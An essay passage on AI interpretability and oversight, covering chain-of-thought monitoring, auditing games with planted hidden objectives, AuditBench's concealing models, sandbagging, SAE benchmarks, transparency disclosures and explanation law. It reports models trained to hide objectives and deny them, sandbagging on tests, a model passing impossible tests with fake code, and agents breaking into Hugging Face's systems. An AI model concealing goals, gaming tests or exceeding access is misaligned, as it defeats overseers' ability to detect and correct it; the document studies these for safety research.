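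Models also do more than they used to. Most of the circuits that researchers have traced explain a single word produced after a short prompt, whereas an agent may work for hours. Describing every activation becomes impractical at about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's record may be far longer, so researchers have to sample and will miss some things. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's answers to see whether the model suspected it was being tested. They detected suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because few of their samples fell near the relevant words. Fifty random samples would miss a relevant passage of 20 tokens 78% of the time in a 4,000-token answer, and almost always in an agent's record of a million tokens.

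Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warned in a 2026 paper, quoted by TechRadar, that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems through "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Performance may improve with each cycle while people learn less about how the systems work. Automation speeds up both the development of new models and the work of explaining them, and nobody knows which it speeds up more. Developers have a commercial reason to apply it to capability first. But Horvitz and West don't think people need to understand every parameter. They think partial understanding can keep oversight meaningful if it reveals risks early.

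Some features may also be impossible to put into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should look for stable representations that affect a model's behaviour but don't correspond to any human concept. A count of labelled features would leave these out or include them under labels that only roughly fit. Both of the new tools would be poorly suited to finding them, because both produce descriptions in human language. If future models rely more on such representations, the part of M that today's tools can't describe could grow.

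### When models reason in writing

For several years, a reasoning model's chain of thought has given developers one source of insight that requires no interpretability research, because people or other models can simply read it. Nanda explains that the chain of thought is informative because a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps while producing a single token. A hard problem requires more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

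What a model writes is still not a complete record of its computation. In the Anthropic experiments on mental arithmetic, the model calculated while writing about something else. Dehaene and Naccache also cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little in common with the method it had used.

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative. In September 2026 OpenAI said that chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. This is only one model, but the drop fits Nanda's explanation, since a model that can perform more steps without writing them down has less need to write. Nanda doesn't think this kind of monitoring will work forever, and he sees tools that read activations as a backup.

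A bigger change would come if developers trained models to reason in vectors, passing activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. Nanda suspects that after enough of this training, the activations might drift away from directions that correspond to human language, and the new tools might fail along with the chain of thought. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes an anonymous researcher at a leading AI company who treats the loss of the chain of thought as one milestone in losing the ability to see what AI is doing. A later milestone for this researcher is a system whose methods people couldn't follow even with its best explanation, much as a 10-year-old couldn't follow how a language model works.

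Developers can choose whether to keep a model's reasoning in words. Doing so might make the model somewhat slower or less capable, but it would preserve a method of oversight that already works fairly well.

### Models built to be readable

Researchers can also try to reduce how much needs explaining. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, in which Gao's team found its small circuits. Training repeatedly sets all but the largest weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero.

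One of these models has to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the text.

The OpenAI team estimated that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. A company that spent its usual budget on one would get a far weaker model than its competitors'. Better hardware and training methods might reduce the extra computation, but it would have to fall greatly before anyone built a leading model like this.

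Readable models could still be useful at a smaller scale. The team has tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that a change to a readable part of the first produces the corresponding change in the second. If this worked reliably, people could study a compute-intensive readable copy of one behaviour without changing the main model. Milder measures might also help. Cammarata's retrained image network and the adversarially trained model with the smaller circuit both became easier to explain after changes meant for other purposes, which suggests that making a model readable need not always take 100 times the compute.

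### Buying time

The remaining option is to slow M down. If developers stop enlarging their models for p years while researchers carry on, the formula puts the date of catching up forward by

p × m / (e − m)

In the second row of the table, each year of pause saves one year. In the third row, where explanation is only slightly faster than growth, each year saves two. If both rates are one doubling a year, researchers never catch up without a pause, but a five-year pause would let them catch up and stay caught up. A pause therefore helps most when the two rates are close. This assumes that e stays the same during the pause, which it might not if researchers depend on ever better AI assistants.

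The proposals differ in how much time they would give researchers. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At two doublings a year, six months would give researchers one of the five doublings they need. Amodei's plan to use part of a one- or two-year lead over China would give them at most two to four. In a 2025 statement, the same institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The length of that pause would depend on results, which suits the uncertainty about e, but nobody can say in advance how long it would last. Governments and companies may find that harder to accept than a pause with a fixed end date.

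Delaying new models can also do harm. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* gives the example of research that people might hand over entirely to AI because a faster result would save many lives. A pause on the most capable models could hold up such research.

In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down, because AI can make so much money. He compared trying to slow them to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown was just barely possible if someone produced truly compelling evidence that autonomous AI was dangerous, and he expected that evidence to come most likely from interpretability. If he is right, researchers will have to find a serious danger with their existing tools before companies slow down and give them time to build better ones.

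## Whether present tools find real problems in models

Interpretability can produce compelling evidence of danger only if its tools find real faults. Anthropic's 2027 target of detecting most model problems sets a similar standard. A tool meets this standard by helping people find faults they would otherwise have missed, even if they can explain little of the network.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want to judge the whole field by whether its findings are actionable. A finding is actionable if it informs a decision that people would not have made without it, about something other than interpretability, such as how to retrain a model. They think the field lacks clear signals of success. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, but researchers can publish an interpretability method without showing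 that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work wasn't actionable enough.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a hidden objective into a model and challenged four teams to find it, without telling them how the model had been trained. The objective was to please reward models, as in the later test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases described in its training documents. It then exploited others from the documents that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests a general aim rather than a set of trained habits. They also trained it to conceal the objective from anyone who asked.

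*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the concealed objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing answers. Their success shows that people can uncover a concealed objective without knowing what to look for. It doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the teams that had them also had the data. Four teams is also a very small sample. If each team had a 50% chance of success, three or more would succeed 31% of the time.

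Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good alternative to autoencoders in this game. He took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that fewer tasks need interpretability. Searching the data also worked well for the agents that later audited Haiku.

But questioning a model isn't always enough. In another 2025 game, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Auditors who could only prompt the models and read the answers failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

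### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which at first audited the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models to compare tools on many faults. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

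The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, either by giving them evasive answers to imitate or by a tougher method that also penalised confessions. Using all four combinations of training for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without knowing the behaviour. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right.

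| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues raw text, many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Agent dictates the start of the answer, many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The benefit came mostly from trying many more prompts.

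The best tool, which has the model continue raw text, found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. It may have worked because these models produce text similar to those documents. Faults that arise by accident usually have no documents describing them, so this success rate is a poor guide to how often the tool would find them.

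The agent also tried five tools that read or changed the model's internals. On the same group of models, they raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the milder training against confession. With the tougher training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

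Sparse autoencoders rarely helped, but they clearly did with one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 8 using an autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools that only wrote prompts succeeded in 15 runs. The autoencoder result may also look better than it would on a new model, because this was one of 12 models that the researchers had used while developing their tools.

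The agent didn't always reach the right answer, even when it had good evidence. When given an impossible programming problem, one model wrote code that produced the expected test results and presented it as a real solution. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. Some of the disappointing results may therefore reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent might get better results from the same tools.

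Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none. An agent with ten guesses also has little reason to leave out a doubtful one. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many of a tool's reports are false, as well as how many real faults it finds.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

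Finding a known type of fault should be easier than finding an unknown one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the first task, using probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some probes used the model's activations directly, and others used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers expected the autoencoder's features to help probes detect unfamiliar harmful prompts. If most of the harmful prompts in the training set happen to be long, a probe that can use every number in the activations might learn to flag long prompts, whereas a probe limited to a few readable features seems more likely to use one about harm. The researchers tested this on new types of jailbreak, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, an unsigned set of notes on the experiment, reports that the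 plain probes were nearly perfect and the probes built on autoencoders did worse. The team gave autoencoder research less priority partly for this reason.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across a much wider set of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes on autoencoder features did no better than probes on the original activations, even when the researchers limited the training examples or mislabelled some of them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong simple method.

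*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model towards it, using 500 concepts and two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these marks, which a low mark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero.

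| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used examples instead of the automatic labels to choose the best feature for each concept. Many of the features therefore detected concepts well but were badly labeled. But a method that only counted words scored 0.914, so detecting these concepts required very little understanding of the model. The linear probe did very well at detection but badly at steering, so a direction can reveal a concept without giving people much control over it.

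### Whether the tests were too narrow

Because the labels were poor, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the steering test with better ones in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the user tags on the posts that activated it. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, autoencoders now steered about as well as light retraining, though still not as well as prompting.

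This weakens the AxBench result, but the two studies tested slightly different things. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the list of automatic labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen filtered their candidates and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore showed that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever a developer wants to change. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products. Researchers can use it to check labels, for example. If changing a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the label is probably right.

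Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues object more broadly, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), that the tests in which autoencoders failed all began with a concept the researchers had already chosen. Autoencoders are at a disadvantage in such tests because their features contain less information than the activations they are trained to reconstruct. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody had thought of. For example, researchers have used them to find out which topics make people click on news headlines. A probe can't do this because it has to be trained to detect a concept that someone has already chosen.

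Discovering something unexpected is close to what an auditor needs. But an omission may matter a great deal to an auditor, while a researcher who studies headlines can test each idea on new data and lose little if the list leaves out others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that these tools may miss many features. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be different, but the result is a reason not to be reassured by the 65% of variance that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet captured.

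Marks argues that the harmful-intent experiment was not a good test of autoencoders, because even a perfect one might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. He sees no guarantee that a classifier will generalise better if it uses only a few readable concepts. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that the experiment was only one of several disappointments. He would have accepted autoencoders coming a close second, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that they had failed to find the right concepts.

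Marks guesses that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues used a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had been trained on data in which profession and gender always went together. They identified the gender-related features by hand and removed them, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive but still thinks interpretability has an advantage where no such shortcut exists. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a model's answers reflect its own beliefs or those of the people it is answering,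 if the two agree in all the available data.

### Detecting a fault and explaining one

Anthropic says all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. Such evidence can reveal a new fault or help explain one that people already suspect.

The company's researchers already had reason to be suspicious of the models' behaviour when they investigated Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. The tools helped to explain that behaviour, which is valuable, but they didn't uncover a fault that nobody had noticed. The Russian case is the stronger example by Orgad and colleagues' standard, because the investigation identified training data that developers could correct. The Sonnet investigation mainly showed that the model's perfect test score could not be trusted.

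A system card should also report what people would have found by reading the model's answers alone, so that a reader could see whether the internal evidence added anything. In Opus 4.6's case, the answers revealed suspicion of being tested more often than the sampled descriptions did. To show that the internal evidence mattered in practice, the card would also have to include what the developer changed because of it.

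### Why planted faults are easier

Planting a fault in a model lets researchers count how often a tool finds it, but may also make the fault easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its representations. A tool that compares the model before and after training may therefore reveal the subject without any information about the fault. A natural fault may develop gradually during ordinary training, along with thousands of other changes, and leave no such mark.

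The success rate depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents found it in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group natural faults resemble more. Some natural faults could be easier to find than any of the planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. But a capable model that was deliberately hiding something might be harder to catch than any of the models tested.

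Llama also has natural faults, which the researchers did not remove. An agent that found one of these but missed the planted behaviour would fail the test, even though it had done what a real auditor should do.

If every tool misses a fault, the developer sees the same clean report as if the fault didn't exist, and may learn otherwise only if something goes wrong after release. Some missed faults will never cause visible harm, or will cause harm that nobody traces back to the model. Because these misses aren't counted, the record will tend to make tools look better than they are.

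Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to count, and it can also give a rough idea of how many faults an audit has missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults. That puts the total at about 30, and since the teams found 25 between them, about five remain. The estimate is reliable only if the teams' methods are independent. If both tend to miss the same subtle faults, more than five will remain.

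### What would show that Anthropic had met its goal

Anthropic's public roadmap of October 2026 neither repeats nor withdraws the 2027 target. As of December 2026, a strict reading of "by 2027" leaves only a few weeks, though Amodei may have meant the end of 2027.

The published results are still some way from the target. Even on the easiest group of models, an agent whose tools used the models' internals succeeded in fewer than half of its runs on average. Newer tools and better agents may do considerably better, so these results don't prove that the target can't be met.

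"Reliably detect most model problems" could be read as setting different standards. A tool with a 58% success rate might find each fault 58% of the time, or it might always find the same 58% of faults and never find the rest. The phrase fits the second case better. A reasonable test would require the tool to find more than half of the faults, each in at least nine audits out of ten.

In a test of such a tool, the number of different faults matters more than the number of models. With 14 faults, the tool would have to find at least 11 to give reasonable confidence (at the usual 5% level) that its true detection rate is above one half. With 100 faults, 59 would be enough. Outsiders should choose the faults after the developer has finished the tool, plant them in several ways, and include some models without planted faults so that false alarms count against the tool.

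Natural faults need a different kind of test. Before releasing a model, the developer could give an outside body a sealed list of every fault its tools had found. A year later, that body would check what share of the faults discovered since release were on the list. The test would still miss faults that nobody had discovered, but the developer could no longer choose which cases its tools were judged on.

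Each test also needs a comparison group of equally skilled auditors who can question the model and search its data but can't look inside it. If they find just as many faults, the result can't be attributed to interpretability. People may also disagree about what counts as looking inside. Marks doesn't consider a probe an interpretability method if people use it only to classify and learn nothing from the direction it finds. By that standard, very accurate probes could detect most of a model's problems without meeting Anthropic's goal, so Anthropic would need to say beforehand whether probes count.

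## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders can test a company's detection tools only if the company lets them. For most leading models, only the developer has the weights, the training data and many of the test results. Better interpretability methods won't change this, because companies decide what to share, and laws can alter those decisions.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

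Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured this secrecy with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information it has disclosed, such as the size of its training data. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond.

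| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much the companies changed. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new to the index and averaged below 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49.

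Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. The researchers wrote the missing reports for six companies, which scored about half as much as the companies that wrote their own, partly because only a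 company can reveal what it hasn't yet published.

Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs said that it trained one model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for the next.

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points in this area, and eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the basic properties of their training data. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell how far a high score reflects memorised answers. Google argued that details of its computing power could help competitors and attackers. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits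 also discourage companies from describing their data. IBM earned all 34 points, so disclosure is possible. But its model cost only about $10 million to build, and IBM probably had less to lose than a company with a leading model.

### What outsiders can learn from open models

Releasing a model's weights earns a company one point out of 100, but it probably matters more for interpretability than any other indicator. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, so independent researchers can't use them on closed models. Yet a common reason for doing this research is worry about the most powerful models, which are often closed. An outsider can ask Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and vary the question, but can't switch off the feature inside the model that represents Texas.

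Open-weight models are good substitutes for testing a method. When Nanda rebuilt the Jacobian lens on a Qwen model, he gave people outside Anthropic a reason to believe the technique works, but he couldn't check what Anthropic had reported about Claude.

They are less reliable as evidence about a particular closed model. In 2024 many language models claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated the mistake in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that some of the most active parts of the model were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Closed models may have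 made the mistake for the same reason, since they learned from similar text, but no outsider could repeat the experiment on them.

A fault that comes from one company's training is even harder to study this way. Only Anthropic's own training data could explain Opus 4.6's answers in Russian, for example. Open weights don't solve this unless the data is open too. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights, but scored only 32 and 26 on the index. Researchers can find out what a neuron in these models does, but can't search the training data for the examples that produced it.

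In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the US president, and later the UK Parliament, a much more optimistic account. It said that critics often described AI models as black boxes but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Signatories of the statement included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

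Researchers who worked on the problem rejected the claim. Nanda said that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". In the same year, GPT-4 had failed to describe most neurons well even in GPT-2 XL, an older model with open weights. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim to US senators but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares, prominent critics of AI companies, knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

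Publishing weights is also risky, because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. Developers can avoid these risks by letting a few outsiders work inside the company instead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

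In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Anthropic had already let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review parts of its risk reports. METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* with access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review still depended on documents and answers that the company supplied.

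Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. It can therefore examine how Anthropic tests its models, but it would struggle to trace a circuit without knowing the architecture.

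Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work and also does other business with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had warned against such ties in an open letter.

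OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses for alignment. Goodfire will analyse models during training. This project is the closest of the four to interpretability, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

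Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees the six may talk to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

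Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the access Altman promised. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

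Apollo can't finish its four months before March 2027, so it is too early to judge what this access will reveal. The companies grant all of this access voluntarily and choose their evaluators. It would be harder for them to withdraw access if the law required it.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has two main provisions on explanation, both for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that makes a system to design it so that the company using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly harms ask the company that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

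Neither provision has much practical effect yet. Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and applies from 2 August 2026. However, it depends on the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a loan applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

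Europeans already have a similar right under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used. Disclosing an algorithm or other complex formula would not be enough, but the court didn't require an account of every step in the calculation. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

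The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including large language models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

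Developers do not have to publish most of this information. The main exception is a summary of the training data. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the EU's code of practice for these developers, expect these summaries to raise scores in later editions of the index. None of these duties requires a developer to explain how a model computes an answer.

Under an older US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the regulation that implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed credit application. If the lender refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 guidance that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

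### One refused loan

Suppose a US lender uses a neural network to score applicants and requires 90 points. It uses an attribution method to divide each score among three factors. One applicant gets 65 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 32 |
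| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 65 | 90 | 110 |

The official commentary on the regulation lets lenders choose between at least two ways of finding the main reason for a refusal, and the choice can change the reason they give. Here, the applicant's biggest shortfall is 15 points for credit history when compared with people who barely passed, but 20 points for debt when compared with all applicants.

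Say the lender chooses the first method and writes that the main reason was "length of credit history". The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why this factor counted against the applicant. If the network relied on this factor, the letter can be legally adequate.

The letter does not show how the network used that information. The network might have combined a short credit history with an address to form a feature for "recently moved to this country", then used that feature to lower the score. This could be discrimination by national origin, which the same Act prohibits, but the applicant could not tell this from the letter. A researcher with access to the weights could look for such a feature, switch it off and see whether the score rose above 90.

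The law requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered. Lenders can't easily guarantee this when the reasons come from attribution scores, which can be little better than guessing how a change to an input would affect the result.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the lender shouldn't use such a network at all. She set out her case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a simple model meant to explain a complex one agrees with it 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case in ten. If the two always agreed, the lender could use the simple model instead.

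Rudin says that, contrary to what many people assume, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones for data in tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as income or age. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Her general reason for expecting such results is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

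Rudin has also tested this on loans. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box from credit data and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the most complex methods were at most about one percentage point more accurate than simpler ones, so it instead submitted a model people could read directly.

If the lender in the example used a model that only added up points for the three factors, the table would show the whole calculation. The model would have no hidden feature for recent immigrants, although credit history could still stand in for immigration status. Even with a fully readable model, the main reason would still depend on whom the lender chose to compare the applicant with.

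One reply is that Rudin's advice doesn't extend to systems that work with text or images. A single pixel or word has little meaning, and nobody has built a readable language model that can compete with the leading ones. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need far too much computation to do so. Rudin has helped build image classifiers that display similar parts of training pictures to explain their answers, but these are much narrower than a language model. A lender that wants a language model to read bank statements can follow her advice only by giving up the idea or by limiting the model to extracting figures that people can check.

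Others doubt that readable models lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a good reason to test how people use readable models, but it isn't an argument for unreadable ones, which would be no easier for a regulator or an applicant to challenge.

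Companies also have a commercial reason to resist Rudin's proposal, since competitors can easily copy a model that consists of three rules. Companies could keep the rules secret, as the owner of COMPAS did with its formula, but a refused applicant would then know no more than if the lender had used a neural network. The proposal therefore helps applicants only if lenders also disclose their models.
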